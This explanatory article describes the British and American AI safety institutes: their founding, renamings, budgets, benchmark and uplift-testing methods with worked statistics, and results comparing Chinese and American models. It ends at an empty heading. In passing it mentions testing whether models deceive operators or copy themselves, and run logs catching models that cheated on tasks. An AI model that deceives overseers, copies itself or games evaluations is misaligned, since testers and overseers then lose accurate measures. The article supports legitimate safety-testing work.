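# National AI safety institutes: how governments test frontier models and what developers must tell them

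## What are the national AI safety institutes, and why were they set up?

National AI safety institutes are small government bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Britain and the United States launched the first two in the same week of November 2023, and several other governments followed. The institutes employ researchers and engineers rather than inspectors. They have almost no legal power to demand access to models, so they mostly rely on developers to grant it voluntarily.

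Both of the original institutes have since changed their names, the American one twice. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The American institute has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

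### What they test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a legal letter, so nobody, including its developer, knows in advance everything it can do. The frontier moves quickly, so a model keeps the label only for a while. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, acknowledges that people dispute the term. It also includes some narrow systems, meaning AI built for one specific task, where the potential for harm is high.

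An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One common tool is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare models or check one against a threshold. Many evaluations don't use a benchmark. For example, specialists might spend days trying to trick a model out of its refusals, then report how they succeeded. In 2023, the UK government used the working definition "systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties" and added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test.

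The founding paper set four subjects for the early tests. Testers would measure "dual-use" capabilities, which are useful to both legitimate and malicious users, such as skill in biology or hacking. They would study effects on society, including biased outputs, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions. They would attack models' safeguards to see how well they held up. They would also check whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people tried to intervene, because these abilities might lead to a loss of human control.

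### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023, the companies that built frontier models did most of the testing internally, and nobody outside could verify the results. The UK government criticised this, and the lack of a common testing standard, in the founding paper for its AI Safety Institute. In its launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that developers would no longer be "marking their own homework".

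Some tests also require secret information. To find out whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent, a tester has to know what real help would look like, and governments keep some of that knowledge classified. The UK government concluded that only governments could run evaluations touching on national security. This argument does not depend on distrusting developers, since even an honest one would lack the information.

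The release of ChatGPT had also alarmed ministers. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the institute's founding paper. The institute's official mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. *Apply to join AISI*, the AI Security Institute's recruitment page, gives much the same reason for its creation, which is that the government needed technical expertise at its centre to act responsibly on AI.

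The founding paper stated that the institute was not a regulator. The institute would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. The paper explained that, given the state of the science, an evaluation may fail to find the limits of what a model can do. There was probably also a practical reason, since the institute's work depended on access to models that companies had only pledged to provide.

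ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, draws a useful comparison with car safety. The American road safety agency crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. The AI institutes took on a similar testing role but do not prescribe standards. They have published some of their results, though the American institute stopped doing so in 2026.

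### The founding, November 2023

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced in April 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. On 26 October Sunak said a permanent AI Safety Institute would follow. The government launched the institute on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. Donelan explained the change to a House of Lords committee in a letter the same day, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023).

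Britain billed the institute as the world's first, and it launched with a working research team after four months of recruiting. Hogarth stayed on as chair. The Taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, went to policy staff in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent department. The institute's three functions were evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

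President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. On 1 November, as the summit opened, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, promised in the British press release that the British and American institutes would work "in lockstep". NIST is the country's measurement agency, so it was well suited to testing but not to enforcement. It calibrates instruments, keeps official time and helps industry write voluntary standards.

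Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up their own institutes in 2024, and France and India announced theirs in early 2025. The European Union gave similar work to its AI Office, which, unlike the others, also enforces a law. Many of these bodies cooperate through an international network.

### Executive orders and statutes

Presidents have set American policy on frontier models largely through executive orders, which direct executive branch officials to take or stop some action. According to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, each order has a number, appears in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) and cites the authority behind it.

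A statute is a law that Congress passes, and it can create new duties for companies and new powers for agencies. An executive order can only direct agencies in using powers that the Constitution or a statute has already given them. To compel a private company to report something, a president must therefore cite a statute that already allows the government to ask for it.

A new president can also revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, whereas repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and mentioned doing so in the opening lines of a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

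### New names, and what changed with them

Britain was the first country to rename its institute. Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor in a new Labour government, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

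Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, disagreed. He objected in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope without making clear who, if anyone, would deal with it.

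Birtwistle was right that something was cut, since the 2023 list included biased outputs, but the cut was narrow. The AI Security Institute still lists research on cyber misuse, safeguards and whether people can keep control of AI systems. Some of its work on society also remains, with one line of research on how AI could influence people's views and another on how society can absorb the technology safely.

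The American change of June 2025 went further, at least on paper. "Safety" left the name, and "standards and innovation" replaced it. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee in March of that year give CAISI five areas of focus:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
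- protecting it from adversaries

The same slides show that the centre tests models for dangerous abilities in the cyber, chemical and biological domains, and chairs a taskforce of other agencies for this purpose, though nothing in that list suggests it. The centre's stated aims had changed much more than its testing had.

The second American renaming followed from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST had retitled its long-standing topic page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017), by the next day.

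The new name can mislead because the AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order uses the term for everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, including systems that only make predictions or recommendations. CAISSI therefore has no special mandate to test superhuman AI, and it tests the same commercial models as before.

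The episode also shows the limits of an executive order. The order covers agencies' letters, websites and policy documents, but not existing rules, contracts or grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could not change the statutory definition, so it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress to consider. It also does not bind the states, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, promptly ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

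### What the US institute is for now

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's own page, presents it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and research on commercial systems. It has six tasks:

- to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards
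- to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
- to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition
- to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden means of access or control
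- to develop evaluation methods and run tests together with other agencies, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence services
- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and secure American dominance of international standards

The second task is the closest to the original idea of a safety institute. It is limited to "demonstrable risks", and NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Those examples do not include loss of control, which was on the British list from the start.

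Little of this seems new since the autumn. The list still uses the name Department of Defense, although NIST's March 2026 slides already used the abbreviation for its newer name, the Department of War. Most likely somebody took the 2025 text and replaced "AI" with "SI".

### Money and staff

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce, through NIST |
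| Founding money | £100 million, for the whole Taskforce | up to $10 million, in the 2024 budget |
| Current budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Staff | more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | "tiny", according to ABC News |

Britain's £100 million was the initial investment in the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose remit was wider than testing, so the drop to £66 million does not mean that the testing budget was cut by a third. In the institute's founding paper, the government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. On top of its budget, the institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

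The American figure of $10 million comes from ABC News, which puts it at about an eighth of the British budget. That is roughly right, since £66 million is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Some accounts give a larger American sum for 2026, most likely because they count more than the centre. An appropriation for AI across all of NIST would also pay for its Information Technology Laboratory, which works on AI measurement and standards.

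The $10 million figure understates the American effort in one respect, because the taskforce that the centre chairs also draws on experts from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, whose salaries presumably come out of other budgets. The centre has to coordinate them without a permanent director. The last one resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

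## How does an institute turn a worry about a capability into a benchmark?

Testers start with a particular harm, because nobody can test a model for danger in general. They work out which skills someone would need to cause that harm and look for tasks that exercise those skills. They then set the model up to perform as well as it can, have people attempt the same tasks for comparison, score the answers, estimate how much chance could have affected the score, and compare the result with a threshold. Each step involves choices that can change the result, so two careful teams can report different scores for the same model.

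Shared rules for making these choices are recent. On 30 January 2026 the US institute, then called CAISI, published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, in which software grades the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide reflects CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with American developers. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and the comment period ended on 31 March. In July the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), a companion for outside testers with more detail on how to get the best performance out of a model.

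### From a harm to a list of skills

One worry is that somebody with little training could use a model to hack into an organisation's network and reach its data. Another is that a novice could use a model to carry out a viral rescue, which means recovering infectious virus from genetic material.

Both are too broad to score, so testers break them into smaller tasks. An intruder has to find a weakness in some software, write code that exploits it, move from one computer to the next and stay unnoticed. A viral rescue requires someone to plan the work, choose suitable materials and methods, handle them properly in the laboratory, and work out why an experiment failed. A model with the right tools can attempt all of the cyber work itself, because it all happens on computers. In the laboratory, it mostly gives advice that a person has to carry out.

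The International Network calls the skill that a test is meant to measure a "measurement construct". It advises testers to define the construct precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its component skills separately. A model may be expert at finding weaknesses but very poor at avoiding detection, and an average score would hide that difference. Testers also have to argue for construct validity, meaning that the test measures the skill it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice quiz about computer networks might predict hacking ability, or it might mostly test recall of textbook material.

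Ideally, testers settle all this before they start testing the model. Under preregistration, a practice borrowed from other sciences, a team reviews and approves its planned experiments and a draft of its results report in advance. A team that picks its measure after seeing the scores can easily, without meaning to, pick the one that confirms what it expected.

### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest option. Testers put hundreds of questions to a model and grade the answers automatically. For the biology example, the questions might ask which method suits a given step, or what probably caused a particular failure. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could follow its answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) called automated tests "broad but shallow" in an early statement of its methods, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*.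 It used them to decide where its experts should look more closely.

Agent tasks test whether a model can do the work, not just describe it. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a command line in a loop, choosing each step based on the last result. In a typical cyber task, known as capture-the-flag, the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text, which proves the break-in. However, each task tests only one or two skills, and the tester has already identified the target for the agent. In biology, agent tasks cover only the digital part of the work. For example, the AI Security Institute tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, and released the results in October 2026.

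A simulated network, or cyber range, tests the separate hacking skills together. Engineers build a set of virtual computers that resembles an organisation's network, and the agent has to get from an entry point to a goal several machines away. In one exercise, the AI Security Institute ran seven models on two ranges it had built for the purpose. An agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time will complete the whole sequence only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), if the steps are independent and it gets one try at each. Good scores on separate tasks therefore don't show that an agent could complete an intrusion, and finishing a range is stronger evidence that it could. Real networks also have staff watching them and oddities that have built up over years, and a range has only as much of this as its builders include.

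Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that may use the model or a control group that has only ordinary tools, such as internet search, then compare the groups' success rates. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference can be attributed to the model. Of the four kinds of test, this one most closely matches the fear about biological misuse, because its participants include novices. But it is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new release.

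In 2025, the research group Active Site ran a laboratory study that found no clear uplift among novices who used LLMs. One explanation was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, which people gain only by doing the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 gave correct advice more often, so the original result may no longer hold. By grading advice, the reanalysis came close to turning an uplift study into a question set, which is far easier to repeat on new models. But a question set can't show whether a novice with good advice would succeed in the lab.

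### Choosing the tasks

Most testers begin with existing benchmarks. The International Network recommends reading individual questions by hand, because a benchmark's title is a poor guide to its contents. Difficulty matters too. If every leading model scores 95%, the benchmark is "saturated" and no longer distinguishes between them. A benchmark on which every model scores zero doesn't distinguish between them either.

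Another risk is contamination. If a model's training text included the benchmark, the model may reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

Companies also write benchmarks for government use. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the US institute. It is meant to help agencies judge the risks that models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

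Software can instantly check whether an agent has found a hidden piece of text, but judging a laboratory plan takes an expert. A team in a hurry will tend to measure what is easy to grade, which can distort its choice of benchmark. The International Network therefore wants testers to justify any decision to automate grading.

### Getting the model to do its best

A tester who simply types in a question may seriously underestimate what a determined user could get from the model. Testers therefore try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation, or performance optimisation in the AI 800-2 draft. They can refine the instructions, supply tools, generate many answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as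 a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

A cyber score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the token budget. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and testers usually cap how many an agent may use on a task. The AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security company, found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. The institute also found that raising the caps changes how quickly frontier models appear to improve.

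The right amount of elicitation depends on whose abilities the test is supposed to represent. UK AISI varies its elicitation to imitate attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources. A well-funded hacking group could build an elaborate system around a model, but the novice in the biology example probably couldn't. Plain prompts may be more realistic for testing what the novice could do, at least until someone more skilled publishes a ready-made tool.

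If a model refuses to answer a question about hacking, an automatic grader will normally mark it wrong, even if the model could have answered correctly. When testers leave a developer's safeguards on, the scores therefore reflect both the model's ability and its refusals. The International Network asks testers to record whether the safeguards were on and explain why.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. A team that tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result has partly found a prompt that suits those questions. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups. Testers explore with perhaps two to five questions, use 70–80% of the total to tune their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score.

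These proportions are only a rule of thumb, and the network adds that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage. Splitting a small benchmark leaves few questions for the final result. A tester who starts with 200 would have only 40 to 60.

### Human baselines and scoring

A score of 65% means little unless we know how people do on the same tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry. For cyber tasks, it uses years of experience instead, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten.

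The meaning of a human baseline depends on who is tested. A model that matches experts might be able to stand in for an expert adviser, but the right test of whether it gives a novice anything new is a comparison with a novice using a search engine. Good baselines are expensive because experts' time is expensive, and NIST notes in a list of open questions about AI measurement that many evaluations lack relevant baselines.

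Scoring is simple when software can verify the result, as in capture-the-flag exercises. For open-ended answers, such as a plan for a laboratory procedure, specialists write a rubric that states what an answer must contain to reach each level. People can apply the rubric, but testers increasingly use another language model. They then need to compare a sample of its marks with human marks, because a model that marks too generously will raise every score in the test.

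Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. One common measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k tries. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This may be the right measure for the cyber example, since a hacker can often fail nine times and get in on the tenth. A novice in a laboratory can't easily tell good advice from bad and may lose weeks to a wrong answer, so the success rate on a single try is a more relevant measure. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers sent NIST their findings on a related subject, how reliably AI agents perform.

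### Inspect

In April 2024 the UK institute released the software it uses for much of this work, which anyone can download and modify. The software's documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, divides a test into three parts. The dataset holds the questions and either correct answers or guidance for the grader. The solver is everything that happens between the question and the final answer, including elicitation. The scorer grades the result.

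The documentation includes a small example that tests whether a model can keep track of people's false beliefs. In one question, Hannah and Noah enter a patio where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it, and the correct answer is the pantry.

The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer and has the model criticise it. A language model, called separately, then grades the final answer.

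The biology question set would work in much the same way, with a specialist's rubric as the grading guidance. For the cyber example, the dataset would hold the hacking challenges, the solver would be an agent with a command line, and the scorer would check for the hidden text. Inspect can run such an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's code away from other systems. Inspect also has a "human agent" setting that lets testers give people the same computing tasks to get a baseline.

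Because the parts are separate, a tester can change the prompt or swap in another company's model without changing anything else. Inspect comes with UK AISI's collection of over 200 ready-made evaluations, and it keeps a log of each run. Testers use these logs to find misread instructions, software faults and cases where a model cheated.

### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model answers 130 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly, a score of 65%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things this score could estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on those particular 200 questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions that the 200 represent. Testers who worry about misuse usually want generalised accuracy, since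 an attacker's questions won't come from the benchmark.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For generalised accuracy, with n questions, one run of each and a proportion p correct, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors either way, so here it runs from 58.4% to 71.6%. If the threshold is 60%, the tester can't say with confidence that the model has passed it. A model whose true accuracy was exactly 60% would score 65% or more about one time in twelve. With the same score on 350 questions, the interval would just clear the threshold.

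Running the same 200 questions again seems an easy way to get more data, but it helps much less than one might expect. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Let pᵢ be its chance of answering question i correctly on any one run. The noise then has two components:

- W, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), comes from inconsistency within each question.
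- B, the variance of pᵢ, comes from some questions being harder for the model than others.

Together they add up to p(1 − p). With k runs of each question, the standard errors are

SE of benchmark accuracy = √(W / nk)

SE of generalised accuracy = √(B / n + W / nk)

More runs shrink W in both formulas but don't change B, because running the same questions again gives no information about questions that aren't on the list.

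Suppose the model has a 95% chance of correctly answering each of three-fifths of the questions and a 20% chance for each of the rest. Its average is still 65%, W is 0.0925 and B is 0.135.

| Runs of each question | SE, benchmark accuracy | SE, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 2.6 points |

After ten runs that still average 65%, the interval for benchmark accuracy is about 63.7% to 66.3%, which is above the 60% threshold. The interval for generalised accuracy is about 59.7% to 70.3%, which still includes the threshold. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave its lower end at 59.9%, so the tester needs new questions.

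By the same arithmetic, a final score based only on held-back questions is less precise. With 50 unseen questions and one run of each, the standard error is 6.7 points, twice as large as with 200.

In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, some pairs of real models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. One model in each pair was better on the test, but there was no good evidence that it was better at the subject. These calculations assume that the questions are roughly a random sample, but experts write the questions that occur to them, and several may concern the same scenario, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

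### What the mixed models add

AI 800-3 also recommends a technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model j has an ability aⱼ, each question i has a difficulty dᵢ, and

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ − dᵢ

where pᵢⱼ is the chance that model j answers question i correctly. The logarithm converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. A model with an ability of 0.62 has a 65% chance on a question of difficulty 0, and a 41% chance on one of difficulty 1. The statistician treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, which makes it possible to reason about questions that nobody has written yet.

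Defence engineers use mixed models for a similar reason, but with days of testing in place of an AI benchmark's questions. Equipment may behave differently from one day to the next, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains how mixed models let engineers account for this and still draw conclusions that apply beyond the few days of testing.

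Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks. It gave much the same accuracy figures as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the bell curve, but testers can check some of these against the data.

The estimated difficulties also show which questions are hard for models. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the models. The estimates correlated only weakly with the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. If people and models do differ, a tester can't assume that a model that solves "expert" questions will also solve the easy ones.

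The method also separates the two kinds of noise: variation between questions and variation between repeated runs of the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the table problems showed more variation between questions and less between repeated runs. A tester with money for more work should therefore lean towards new questions for the tables and repeated runs for the logic.

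The UK institute has a related method called HiBayES, which handles data with several layers, such as repeated runs of each question and questions grouped by subject. The institute warns that conventional analysis, which ignores these layers, can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

### The arithmetic of uplift

Chance is a bigger problem in uplift studies, where every data point is a person. With m people in each group, a success rate of p₁ with the model and p₀ without it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀ and its standard error is

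SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / m)

If a study has 50 novices in each group, and 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard error is 8.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +27 points. The model might more than double a novice's chance of success or slightly reduce it, so a small study that finds no significant uplift offers only weak reassurance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 10 points, researchers would need about 290 people in each group, a large number to supervise in a laboratory.

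Official guidance on such studies is still at an early stage. The International Network left them out of its best practice document and referred readers to RAND, a research organisation. On 24 November 2026 the US institute published an initial draft of its own guidance, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

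### Comparing the result with a threshold

To base a decision on a benchmark score, an institute needs a threshold. In the cyber example, this might be completing a simulated attack from start to finish, and in the biology example, matching experts at troubleshooting. Statistics can't determine the threshold, so someone has to judge that a model at that level would make the feared harm noticeably more likely. There is usually less evidence for that judgement than for the score.

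A threshold taken from a human baseline has its own error. Suppose the 60% threshold is the average score of a small group of experts, with a standard error of 4 points. If that error is independent of the error in the model's score, the model's 5-point lead has a standard error of about 5.2 points, so the tester can't be sure that the model is ahead.

When the interval includes the 60% threshold, as it does for 130 correct answers out of 200, the tester has not shown that the model is above or below it. The right response depends on whether a false alarm or a missed capability would be worse. Under a strict rule, the model passes the threshold only if the whole interval lies above 60%, which takes 134 correct answers. A cautious rule raises the alarm unless the whole interval lies below 60%, so 107 correct answers are enough. Testers should choose the rule before they see the score. Outsiders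 can check that choice only if the threshold is public, and the cyber benchmark under the June 2026 executive order is classified.

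## What have the institutes' tests found?

The first published results came from two joint tests by the American and British institutes, which reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December. The institutes tested both models before release, covering biology, hacking and software development. In the American institute's part of the o1 test, the model solved 45% of 40 public cyber challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%.

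The later evaluations of named models on NIST's news list are all of Chinese models, with American models included mainly for comparison.

### The American reports on DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. NIST said DeepSeek's models trailed the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

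V3.1's gap with GPT-5 varied by subject. V3.1 scored 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, less than a point below GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, it solved 40.0%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI reported these figures in December 2025 in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, and CAISI judged it only a modest improvement overall.

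DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, came out in April 2026. CAISI tested it that month on nine benchmarks in five subjects and published the results on 1 May.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the set) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing reported faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
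| PortBench | rewriting tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | hard science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

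DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found that it performed as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both could be reporting their scores accurately. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, so they disagree mostly about which tests to count.

V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, but three of those are mathematics competitions on which all the models score close to full marks. It is 14 to 17 points behind on capture-the-flag challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report included none of those three, though DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. V4 Pro's weaker results on unseen tasks could mean that its training data included the public benchmarks, or that the private tasks need skills it lacks. The scores alone are not enough to tell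 which.

### How to count a lag in months

CAISI combines the benchmarks using an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. It gives each model an ability, like a student's, and each task a difficulty, like an exam question's. The two are linked by the same formula as in the simple mixed model described earlier. CAISI gave the five subjects equal weight, and the benchmarks within each subject equal weight.

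It then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

To convert a gap in points into months, CAISI plots every model's ability against its release date. A model belongs to its country's frontier if it beats every earlier model from that country. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a given level and a Chinese model reaching it. CAISI also draws a straight trend line through each country's frontier models, which reduces the effect of chance variation in release dates. In May 2026 it estimated the lag at roughly eight months.

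At the American frontier's recent pace, a Chinese developer that always stayed eight months behind would fall further behind in what its models could do. If GPT-5 was at about V4 Pro's level, the American frontier gained about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6, in February 2026, and another 261 in the two months to GPT-5.5.

The lag also varies by task, even for a single model. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it comparable to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, but to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of about four months.

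The British institute found a similar spread within hacking alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the long attacks against the networks. The institute treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long attack.

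Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a non-government estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, based on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Tester | Tasks | Closest match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | five subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | long simulated attack | below Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |
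| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | four subjects | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | cyber | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | cyber index | closed-weight frontier | 6 to 7 months |

The two overall American figures, eight months in May and six in July, are not directly comparable. Abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, made up a fifth of the May assessment and was left out of the July one, which may explain some of the apparent narrowing. The British comparison is more consistent because the institute limited it to 70 older tasks so that it could compare models over time. It measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in mid-2026.

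### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

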